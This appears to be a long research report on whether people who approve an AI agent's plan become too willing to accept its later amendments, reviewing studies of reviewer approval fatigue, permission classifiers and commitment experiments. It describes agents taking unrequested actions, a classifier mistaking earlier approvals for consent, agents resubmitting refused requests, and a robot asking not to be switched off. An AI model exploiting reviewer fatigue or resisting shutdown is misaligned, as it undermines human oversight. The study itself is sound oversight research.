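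Earlier evidence on sunk effort was poor. One study found that people who had worked harder to choose a product were more likely to keep it when a slightly better one appeared, but several direct replications failed. *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) reported two experiments on continuing a project, with 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online.

Participants saw a series of imaginary projects, each with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success, and decided whether to solve a difficult mental arithmetic problem to advance each one. Some projects then needed a second problem, and participants saw a new chance of success and decided again. The arithmetic did not affect whether a project succeeded. Participants believed they could earn a dollar for each success among five randomly chosen projects, but everyone received $5.

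People were much more willing to do a problem if they had already done one for the same project. When the chance of success was 50%, a typical laboratory participant's willingness, estimated from the statistical model, was about 75% with no earlier effort and 93% after an easier problem. For online participants, the estimates were about 62% and 93%.

These increases probably overstate the influence of past effort, because the two decisions differ in other ways. At the first decision, participants knew that a second problem might follow. At the second, only one problem was left, so they had a better reason to say yes. The analysis also included second decisions only from participants who had said yes to the first problem and solved it correctly. As with the lenient and strict reviewers, part of the rise may therefore come from selection, since the people still being counted were those who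 were alert and willing at that moment.

Bogdanov and colleagues also compared people who had already done a harder problem with people who had done an easier one. Both groups had one problem left, so this comparison avoids the first difficulty. Overall, the amount of earlier effort made no significant difference. People who had done a hard problem first were more likely to continue only when the next problem was also hard. Sunk effort could explain this, but so could selection. Agreeing to a hard problem suggests that someone doesn't mind hard problems, and the analysis adjusted for each person's general willingness to continue but not for their tolerance of hard problems. The researchers add that practice could have made people more confident.

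A better test would give everyone the first problem without asking whether they wanted to do it, randomly assign that problem to one of two projects, and then let people choose which project to finish. Since nobody would have agreed to do the first problem, a preference for the project they had worked on would have to come from the work they had already done.

### Good reasons to consider past spending

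Past spending can legitimately affect a decision if it helps predict the future. Arkes and Blumer discuss an argument by Northcraft and Wolf (1984) that persistence is often sensible, as when a person is waiting for a bus. If buses run exactly every 20 minutes and the person arrives at a random time, their average wait will be 10 minutes. After they have waited 15 minutes, the average remaining wait is only 2.5 minutes, so they have a better reason to stay than when they arrived. But if the route might be closed, a long wait is also evidence that no bus is coming.

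Reputation is another good reason to continue. People in the trust experiments sent more money to someone who had finished a failing project, so a manager who stops one may be trusted less later. Switching also has drawbacks, such as penalties for cancelling a contract or the work of starting again. These are all future consequences, so they belong in the decision rule. A manager who says the company has invested too much to stop may be describing these consequences badly rather than making a mistake.

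The experiments differ in which of these reasons they exclude. The TV dinner experiment excludes all of them, but the decision had no consequences. The theatre experiment had real consequences and randomly assigned prices, and ticket holders had no reputation to protect or contract to cancel. However, its statistical evidence is weak. In the arithmetic task, people were given the chances of success, so they could learn nothing more about a project's prospects from earlier work. The rocket engine study equalised the cost of finishing, but someone who had spent months on an engine might expect to build a better one. The plane study excludes the fewest good reasons, because a president might worry about looking unreliable and a nearly finished plane is worth more than an idea.

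The effort a reviewer has put into a plan gives her a good but limited reason to stay with it. Suppose she has spent four hours reading the migration plan. Checking the next amendment will take one hour, while reading a new plan would take five. Staying with the current plan saves her four hours, and it would save the same four hours if she had learned the plan without effort. She can fairly count that saving in the amendment's favour, but it is only four hours of her time, against the risk of losing the customer records.

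## What approval records show about people who review AI agents

People who supervise AI agents at work leave a record of what they approve and refuse. Unlike the experiments on favours and investments, these records show real reviewers judging real proposals, often dozens in a row. But nobody randomly assigned the earlier approvals, so a rise in approvals can have many causes besides commitment.

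### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers who want to change shared software usually submit a pull request, a set of edits that someone else reviews before it becomes part of the project. AI agents now submit them too. Yu and colleagues took a public collection of agents' pull requests on the site GitHub and picked out the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten, which gave them 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and compared the two. Because this compares people with themselves, the rise in approvals between the halves can't come from strict reviewers dropping out.

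| Measure | Earlier | Later | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

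The two approval figures describe the same rise. The 14.5-point gap is larger only because it compares the extremes; the last five tenths average 36.7%, almost exactly the figure for the later half. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Reviewers can also comment without approving or asking for changes. Comment-only reviews fell from about 61% of the total in the first tenth to 52% in the last, which accounts for about 9 of the 14.5 points by which the approval rate rose. So most of the rise came from people approving where they would once have only commented.

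### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, which would be calibrated trust. They may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have stopped inspecting closely after many good experiences, which would be habituation. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell by 22% while approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate left about as many as before.

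But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone reads. A reviewer comments mostly when she finds something to fix, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if she read every line. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That seems too strict, because someone with good evidence that an agent is reliable has a reason to spend less time on each submission, just as a manager checks an experienced employee's work less often than a new one's. The fall in comments is compatible with habituation, but it does little to show whether the cause is habituation or trust.

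The evidence for workload is weaker still. Waiting time is measured from when the agent submits the code, so it includes hours when nobody was looking at it and doesn't show whether reading time rose or fell. If a backlog pushed people to approve, reviews after a long wait should have ended in approval more often, but the average correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08 and not statistically significant.

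Yu and colleagues also tested whether approval changed with a reviewer's experience or only with the date, since companies updated the agents during 2025. They fitted separate models for 343 reviewers and attribute the trend to experience, which had a positive coefficient for 65% of them, compared with 46% for the date. But each person's experience and the date rise together, and half of all the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two. Experience could also improve the code itself, because after a few months people may learn which jobs an agent does well and how to describe them.

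In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. (It fell further in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews.) So reviewers did not become more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, or the mix of work may have changed. If people gave the easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones, human-written changes would have become harder to approve.

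Approval rose by 9.1 points for GitHub Copilot (241 reviewers), 3.8 for Devin (95) and 1.8 for Codex (51), and fell by 1.4 for Cursor (18). These estimates are imprecise, and only Copilot's was clearly different from zero. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by 8 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the change wasn't due to one agent's improvement. But this comparison used just 75 pairs of reviewer and agent, and approval fell for Cursor here too.

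The study didn't measure code quality, so we can't tell whether reviewers made more mistakes at the end than at the start. They might have made fewer if they had held back a lot of good code at first.

Even with such a measure, the study would be weak evidence about commitment, because the pull requests were mostly separate jobs. A reviewer who approved a bug fix in March could refuse a new feature in April without contradicting herself or leaving anything unfinished. The database reviewer's fifth amendment, by contrast, changes a plan that she approved and the company is already carrying out.

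### Approving commands one at a time

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked all users by default for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts and over time developed approval fatigue, meaning they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97%.

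These two numbers are not enough to establish a trend. Anthropic gives no period or sample for either, and between them it introduced auto mode, in which a program called a classifier checks risky actions in place of the user. The people who still approved commands by hand in August may have been a different group from those who did so in March.

If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so that approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless either. The same page reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently don't approve everything out of habit. They object when a proposal is large and readable, and when objecting can still change the whole job.

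An amendment falls somewhere between a plan and a command. The reviewer may read the nine-hour outage as critically as the original plan if it appears in a revised plan, but less critically if it appears as one more box with an "approve" button. The presentation would matter even if she felt no commitment to her earlier approvals. Anthropic doesn't separate first plans from revised ones, so we don't know whether the 39% holds for changes to a plan the user has already accepted.

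### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Approval rates are easier to interpret when the experimenter knows which requests should be refused. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

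The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is better evidence of habituation than the GitHub data, because better code can't explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that many testers had stopped reading the commands. Fifty harmless commands give a reviewer good reason to expect another harmless one, but reading a plainly dangerous command should change her mind.

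There are two reasons for caution about the decline. First, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Second, the refusal rate was 17% early in a session, so most testers missed the danger before much repetition. Habits they brought with them could explain that, as could the low stakes of working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

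Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and its case is stronger if people are bad at reviewing commands. An agent that can work for hours without interruption is also a more valuable product, and Anthropic claims in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they come from a product announcement, not a peer-reviewed paper, and independent researchers have not yet repeated the experiment. Anthropic does recommend, against its own interest, that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

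Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for consent, in some cases the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A classifier has no reputation or self-image to protect, so this error can occur without commitment effects. It comes from reading an approval too broadly, and a human colleague who inherits the migration file could do the same. She might see that the reviewer let the agent change records in the old database and conclude that the approval also covered deleting the database early.

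### Fewer approvals in advance, more interruptions

Refusing a prompt isn't the only way to supervise an agent, because a user can also let it work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions to compare new and experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the main figures. New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

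Automatic approval and interruptions both increased, which suggests that users began checking less in advance and stepping in more often later. Anthropic interprets it the same way. If users had only become less careful, we would expect fewer interruptions. The Decoder calls the increase in interruptions slight, but it adds up over a session. If turns were independent, the chance of at least one interruption in ten turns would rise from 40% to 61%.

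Still, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more care. Users who have turned the prompts off can't refuse a bad action before it starts, so they can only stop it by interrupting. Some of the corrections that new users make at the prompt may therefore show up as interruptions among experienced users, even if the total number of corrections is the same or lower. People also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. Part of the shift comes from the default settings, because at the time everybody started with the prompts on and had to turn them off. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have been more trusting from the beginning.

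Interrupting the agent is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone. It would suit the part of the migration where the agent reformats addresses, as long as the old copy still exists. It would be little use for the amendment that deletes the old database, because the data would be gone by the time the reviewer noticed.

### When people can't tell what they are approving

High approval rates can also come from bad prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions at all. (A few reports involved both problems.)

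We can't tell from damage reports how often approval goes wrong, because nobody files one when it goes right. The reports do show why attention alone may not be enough. A rested and sceptical reviewer who reads "run the address formatter" can't tell that customer data will leave the company, and neither can a colleague who has taken over the file.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, avoided this problem by describing every action in plain language. The study's 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action and approved or refused each one. A second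 group reviewed only the actions an AI model passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
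| The user decided every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 59.6% |
| A model passed some actions to the user | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 53.9% |
| The user set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action got the most prompts and approved the smallest share of unrequested actions. This doesn't fit well with the simple theory that each extra prompt wears people down, though 18 prompts in about ten minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue.

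The high rate in the last group is harder to interpret, because participants who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions, which removed some of the strictest decisions from the count. If they had seen and refused all 31 of the actions that their rules blocked, the approval rate would still have been 58%, so the missing prompts explain only about a third of the gap with the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also assigned some later recruits to this group without randomisation, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

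The result is not good evidence of a commitment effect, even though the group that had made an earlier decision was the most permissive. Of that group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which commits a person only to deciding later. Nobody had approved the lounge pass or a smaller version of it before the prompt appeared.

### Stable preferences and fading skills

A person who keeps saying yes may also just have a stable opinion. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should be able to share in various imaginary situations. Their choices were consistent within each kind of situation and often resembled other people's. A program predicted 66.9% of the choices correctly without using a person's earlier decisions, and it did better when given their answers to one to four earlier requests. So earlier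 permissions can predict later ones because both come from the same preference, as with Heckman's urns whose contents differ from the start and never change.

Preferences also don't determine how carefully people check. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched agents more or less closely depending on how risky a task felt, how far they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. The study recommends that limits on an agent stay in place when it changes its plan. This is sensible for the migration, where an agent allowed to read the old database should need separate approval to change it. But interviews are a weak way to look for commitment effects, because people may not know that an earlier approval influenced them, or may not want to admit it.

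*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that supervising automated systems gradually makes people worse at supervising them. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. That research includes work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and on the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The paper also cites a finding that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

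Amendments matter more when someone supervises by reading the plan, because she depends on learning about every change to it. The evidence on skills is less direct, since some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. If relying on agents has weakened the reviewer's judgment, it has probably weakened her colleague's too, so this decline wouldn't necessarily produce a commitment effect.

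### Which of these data could reveal a commitment effect

None of these studies isolates a commitment effect, but some of the records could be used to look for one. On GitHub, an agent often revises a pull request after the first review. When two people judge the same revision and only one of them approved an earlier version, comparing their decisions is close to comparing the reviewer with the colleague who inherits her file. However, projects don't choose the second person at random. They may bring in someone new because a change looks risky, which would make newcomers seem stricter than they are.

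The GitHub records could also help separate commitment from habituation. Habituation should grow with the number of submissions a person has seen, whether or not she approved them, while commitment should depend on her having approved some. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything, so they had exposure but no earlier approvals to stay consistent with. But people who approve a lot are also more lenient, so the analysis would have to follow changes within each person, and it would need far more than 17 reviews from most of them.

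Anthropic's records of plan approvals contain the kind of decision this report is about, but usually only one person works in a session, so there is no colleague to compare that person with.

The experiment with the dangerous command would be the easiest to adapt. Half of the testers could approve a plan themselves, and the other half could take over a session in which someone else had approved it, with the same documents and the same time to read them. Everyone would then see the same unsound amendment. The main obstacle is that so few people refuse. If 86% of the second group approved the amendment, as in the original experiment, a commitment effect could add at most 14 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect would require about 600 testers in each group.

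## How far the laboratory effects carry over to amendments of an AI plan

The approval records don't isolate a commitment effect, so any estimate of one for the database migration has to come from laboratory experiments. The more closely the reviewer's situation resembles those experiments, the more reliable the estimate is. The five amendments she reviewed were a nine-hour outage, write access to the old database, an outside contractor's tool, a 1% sample check, and deletion of the old database after one day.

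| Effect | What it predicts for the reviewer | Condition present | Condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | Having approved the plan, she grants write access more readily | A free first yes that took some effort | A favour to grant |
| Low-ball | She stays with the plan when the check shrinks to a 1% sample | A stated yes, then worse terms | A promise to the requester |
| Graduated compliance | She accepts nine hours more easily if the outage grows bit by bit | Repeated requests | Small, similar steps and someone giving orders |
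| Reweighting of evidence | She makes too little of the garbled addresses in the test run | A stated judgment before the new evidence | Evidence that follows within seconds |
| Escalation of commitment | She pays for the contractor's tool to rescue a plan she chose | Responsibility for the plan | In most cases, a clear failure |
| Sunk-cost effect | Late in the move, she accepts a bad change because stopping would waste the work | Money and effort already spent | A difference from her colleague, who knows the same costs |

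The low-ball procedure is the closest match in form, but these changes are drastic. The outage becomes much longer, and the share of records checked and the time the company keeps the old database both fall by about 99%. The pooled low-ball experiments showed no sign of the effect where the cost rose by half or more. That threshold may not apply here, because a donation and an outage can't be measured on the same scale.

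### Judging a proposal instead of granting a favour

In most of the compliance experiments, the person who agrees to a request also bears the inconvenience, such as letting strangers into her kitchen or getting up for a study at seven in the morning. A nine-hour outage has little effect on the reviewer who approves it. It mostly affects the customers who can't reach their records and the colleagues who answer their complaints. This probably makes approval more common, but it applies equally to a colleague who takes over the file, so it needn't create a difference between the two reviewers.

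Refusing amendments is also part of the reviewer's job, whereas turning away a charity collector means being slightly unkind. If approving the plan affected how she sees herself, she may now see herself as a careful person who said yes because the agent would compare every record. Wanting to be consistent would then give her a reason to refuse the 1% sample.

People don't always act consistently with their reasons, though. Most of the students who chose a study for its double credit stayed with it after they lost the extra credit. But nobody had asked them to apply a standard, and a reviewer who wrote down "approved because of the full comparison" might find that reason harder to ignore.

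The reviewer also differs from people in low-ball experiments, who had told the requester that they would do something for him. She has given the agent permission but promised it nothing, so she can hold it to the two hours it proposed without going back on her word. She may have promised something to other people, for example by telling the sales director that the move will be over by Sunday. That promise could produce a commitment effect, though her obligation would be to someone who didn't send the amendment. A colleague who takes over the file inherits the deadline without having made the promise.

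### Requests from machines

The low-ball effect disappeared when a different experimenter announced the worse terms, so it may depend on people feeling bound to the person they first agreed with. It is unclear whether people can feel bound to software.

There is some evidence that the laboratory effects can carry over. In *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment by Fogg in which 76 people worked on a task with a more or less helpful computer agent. The agent then asked for help with a colour palette, and people spent more time helping if it had been more helpful to them.

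Their own experiment tested door-in-the-face, which is supposed to work by making people return a concession. A humanoid robot in a German shopping street asked 53 passers-by to help international students for two hours a week for two years. If they refused, it asked them to help once, for two hours. Another 49 people heard only the small request. In the first group, 41.5% agreed to one request or the other, compared with 51.0% in the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a decrease in agreement of about 29 percentage points to an increase of about 10. In the first of the original experiments with human requesters, the increase was 33 points.

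Thirteen of the 53 participants agreed to the two years, a far higher rate than in the earlier experiments, where a person made the request. Perhaps they didn't think saying yes to a robot committed them to anything. If so, they may have felt little need to act consistently with that answer afterwards.

Generosity from a machine can also backfire. In another experiment that Büttner and colleagues describe, a robot asked for a small favour during a game and later for help with a second task. It got less help with the second task if it had offered money for the first favour. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a robot or a person offered passers-by a cookie, sometimes with a $2 coin. The paper concludes that people reject gifts from robots because they suspect bad intentions. A reviewer might be similarly wary of an agent that suddenly offers to give something up.

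The foot-in-the-door effect seems more likely to carry over to machines, because it may depend less on who makes the request. According to Büttner and colleagues, Lee and Liang found a strong effect when a robot made the requests, and the robot's performance and apparent credibility made no difference.

The experiment closest to an exchange with a software agent used a banking chatbot. People asked it whether their debit card would work in the United States, and it then asked them to fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Some were asked for a quick star rating before the questionnaire. With a plain chatbot, the rating request raised agreement to the questionnaire from 63% to 77%. When the chatbot called itself Alex, made small talk and responded to people's answers, the rating request raised agreement from 84% to 95%. A friendly manner therefore added more than the earlier request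 did. But friendliness would affect both the reviewer and her colleague, so it wouldn't count as a commitment effect.

The chatbot result is hard to trust because the researchers left out 22 people who refused to give a rating. If the groups started out equal in size and none of the 22 would have filled in the questionnaire, then about 64% of everyone asked for a rating agreed to fill it in, compared with about 74% of those who got only that request. Asking for a rating first would have raised agreement only if more than about 8 of the 22 had agreed to the questionnaire, a much longer task than the one they had just refused.

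The same problem affects an experiment in the virtual world Second Life. Barbier and Fointiat (2020), in *To Be or Not Be Human-Like in Virtual World*, had a character ask other players to travel to a virtual Rio de Janeiro for a photograph. The character first asked some players for a photograph on the spot. This earlier request raised agreement to the trip from 32.5% to 71.2% when the character looked human, but only from 35.8% to 39.1% when it was a flower, a balloon or a cube.

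These figures exclude the 87 players, out of 287 asked, who refused the request for the first photograph. If all 87 would also have refused the trip, the rates across all characters were 36.2% with the first request and 34.5% without it, which is practically no effect. The contrast between human and object characters is more convincing, unless refusals of the first photograph depended on the character's shape. But a human experimenter controlled every character, and the players may well have assumed so. Barbier and Fointiat therefore tested the effect of the requester's appearance, not of whether the requester was human.

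Ordinary politeness may help a machine gain compliance as much as an earlier request does. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* compared ways for a robot to get a person to move out of its way. Foot-in-the-door, which relies on an earlier request, achieved 46% compliance, the same as the average for the friendly strategies. In some of the answers, people said what they would do, so it's unclear how many would really have moved.

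Machines can also put people under some pressure to continue. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a coach urged people who wanted to stop a tedious visual search to keep practising. They obeyed a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than they obeyed a human one, and how human the robot looked made little difference. The effect may differ for a reviewer, who is in charge of the agent, because the coach was in charge of the participants. At the end of a shared task in another study, a robot asked 106 people not to switch it off, though the experimenter had told them to. A third of them left it on, and those whose role was superior to the robot's were quicker to refuse its request.

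These experiments suggest that an earlier yes can still have some influence when the requester is a machine, but that any sense of obligation is weaker and less predictable than towards a person. They all concern favours or cooperation, and none involved a request for permission to do something risky. Current AI agents also converse much better than the machines in these experiments, which could make reviewers feel either more obliged or more suspicious.

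### Requests minutes apart

An agent's amendments come from the same requester, often in quick succession. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that the foot-in-the-door effect reversed under these conditions. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, also cite evidence that too short a delay can create resistance. However, the chatbot made its second request immediately after the first, and agreement seemed to rise.

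If the second amendment arrives ten minutes after the first, the reviewer hasn't yet learned whether the first was sound. So if she approves more amendments as the afternoon goes on, evidence of the agent's reliability can't justify the increase.

### Five decisions in a row

A small effect could matter if it applies to every decision in a sequence. Suppose all five amendments are unsound, and a reviewer without any commitment effect would pass each of them 40% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five pass is

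$$0.40^5 \approx 1.0\%$$

If commitment adds 7 percentage points to each decision, the chance becomes

$$0.47^5 \approx 2.3\%$$

The 7 points are an invented figure, but they are close to what would remain of the low-ball effect if it shrank as much as typical findings do in replication. How much they matter depends on how careful the reviewer was to begin with:

| Chance of passing one bad amendment | All five pass | All five pass, with 7 points added to each |
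|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 49.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 85.9% |

The risk more than doubles in the first row but stays small. In the last row it rises by 27 percentage points, because the reviewer was already approving most bad amendments.

These figures apply if the harm requires all five amendments, as it roughly does in the migration, where write access is most dangerous once the full comparison and the old copy are gone. If any one bad amendment could cause the harm, a reviewer who passes each 40% of the time would let at least one through 92% of the time. Adding 7 points to her 40% pass rate would raise that to 96%, so almost all of the risk would come from her ordinary errors.

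A reviewer's decisions on successive amendments are probably not independent, so knowing how she decided on one helps predict how she will decide on the next. Suppose half of all reviewers pass a bad amendment 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The average is 40%, but the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer passes all five bad amendments is 8.4%, compared with about 1% if every reviewer passed them 40% of the time. This increase involves no commitment effect, so differences between people can matter more than the effect does.

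Commitment could also build up. If each approval raises the chance of the next by 7 percentage points, from 40% for the first amendment to 68% for the fifth, all five pass 4.2% of the time. In the extreme case, all five decisions depend on a single misunderstanding. A reviewer who wrongly believes that another department keeps a backup may approve all five amendments, while one who knows better refuses them all. If 40% of reviewers have that belief, the chance that all five pass is 40%, the highest possible when each amendment passes 40% of the time.

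The same arithmetic is also a reason to worry less about gradual change, because splitting up a plan doesn't automatically favour the agent. If a reviewer had a 40% chance of passing all five changes as one revised plan, sending them separately would give her five chances to object. All five would be more likely to get through only if she passed each one more than 83% of the time (again assuming independence). That is quite possible when no single change looks absurd.

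However, an agent may resubmit a refused amendment with a new reason, since rewriting a request takes it very little time. If the reviewer judged each version independently and the agent could try three times per amendment, a 40% chance of passing would become 78%, and all five amendments would get through 30% of the time. With the extra 7 points, all five would get through 45% of the time. A real reviewer would probably remember her refusal. If she becomes stricter when asked again, these figures are too high, but she might also give in to end the exchange.

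### What the original reviewer knows

The commitment effect is a difference between the judgments of two equally informed reviewers, only one of whom approved the plan. In practice, the one who approved it usually knows more about it. She may remember, for example, that she accepted write access for the agent only because a comparison of all the records would reveal any damage. When the agent later asks to check just 1% of the records, she can see that this would remove the safeguard for the earlier change. Her colleague can read both amendments and still miss the connection if nobody wrote it down.

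Suppose the original reviewer would pass a bad amendment 47% of the time and an equally informed colleague would pass it 40% of the time. The commitment effect is then 7 percentage points. But a colleague who has only an hour to read the file might pass it 55% of the time, so giving her the decision would make a bad approval 8 points more likely than leaving it with the original reviewer.

Reopening the whole plan for each amendment also takes longer. If a full review takes five hours and reviewing only the amendment takes one, as before, five amendments take 25 hours to review instead of 5. The company may have to run the old system for longer, and people who have arranged their weekend around the move can't rely on any date.

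Many amendments are also corrections. If the original estimate of two hours was wrong, it is much better for the reviewer to find out before the move than during it. If every amendment led to a long and hostile review, the people who set up the agent would have a reason to make its first plan as broad as possible, with a twelve-hour outage and write access from the start. That would reduce the number of amendments without making the company safer.

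### The missing experiment

An experiment to measure the size of the commitment effect would have to vary who approved the earlier changes independently of whether those changes came gradually or in a single step. Every participant would then decide on the same final amendment.

| | Four earlier changes, one at a time | The same four changes in one revision |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved them | A | B |
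| A colleague approved them | C | D |

The participants should be people who review technical changes at work, and the experimenters would assign them to the groups at random. All of them would read the same plan, changes and reasons, for the same length of time. Groups C and D would learn that the colleague had moved to another department, so that they wouldn't take the handover as a sign of doubts about the plan. The final amendment would be to delete the old database after one day.

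For half of each group, this amendment would be unsound for a reason that a careful reader could find. For example, the original plan might state that the accounts department won't check the transferred records until the end of the month. For the other half, the plan would state that the department had already checked them. If approving the earlier changes raises the acceptance rate for both versions, it has made people more lenient. If it raises the rate for only the unsound version, it has made them worse at telling the two apart.

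The plan and the four earlier changes should be so sensible that nearly everyone approves them. This would largely avoid the problem with Staw's design, in which people who chose a division also preferred it. If someone refused a change, a manager could put it through, and the analysis would still count the person who refused in their original group. Excluding people who refused would bias the comparison, as in the chatbot and Second Life experiments.

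If *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are the shares of people who accept the unsound amendment, the average commitment effect is

$$\frac{(A - C) + (B - D)}{2}$$

and the extra effect of having approved the changes one at a time is

$$(A - C) - (B - D)$$

If people simply lose track of gradual changes, *A* should exceed *B* and *C* should exceed *D* by about the same amount, and the second figure should be near zero. If Gilbert's argument about Milgram's switches is right, the second figure should be positive.

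To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 47%, the experiment would need about 1,600 people to judge the unsound amendment, and another 1,600 to judge the sound one if the experimenters wanted to measure the effect there too. Detecting a commitment effect that is 7 points larger after gradual changes would take about four times as many people. The experimenters could also tell half of the participants that a human engineer had written the amendments, without changing the documents. Comparing the commitment effect in the two halves would show whether people feel less bound by an earlier yes when the request comes from software.

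## Ways to reduce the pull of earlier approvals, and how they were tested

Most experiments on reducing commitment have studied managers or students deciding whether to keep funding a failing project. These experiments are the best available guide to what might help the database reviewer, but a measure that makes people drop bad projects may also make them refuse good amendments.

### Handing the decision to someone else

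In a 1987 article, Barry Staw and Jerry Ross recommended replacing the original decision makers partway through a project, or having different people make the early and late decisions. In the migration, the reviewer would approve the plan and her colleague would decide on the amendments. This should remove any commitment effect, because the colleague would not have approved anything earlier.

Staw found that people put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. The advice depends on this finding, which later studies have only partly reproduced. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, repeated and extended his experiment, with mixed results. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence of stability over time. Stability would matter for the migration because there are five amendments. Once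 the colleague has approved one, she has a decision of her own to defend, so the company might need a new person each time.

Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested Staw and Ross's advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The employees read a realistic case in which a division had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. The employees could stop or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. Stopping was the better choice because it would lose $60,000, while continuing would lose $80,000 on average.

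Half of the employees read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half read that their predecessor had. They also read either that the decision showed good judgment, or that it showed poor judgment and could be seen as a disaster.

| Who had authorised the spending | Continued after blame | Continued after praise |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 9 of 29 (31%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| A predecessor | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

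Dunegan and colleagues call this conditional support for changing the decision maker, but the counts don't support doing it routinely. Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of employees who had made the decision themselves continued with it, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After praise, those who had inherited the decision were 28 percentage points less likely to continue than those who had made it (*p* is about 0.03). After blame, they were 19 points more likely to continue (*p* is about 0.14).

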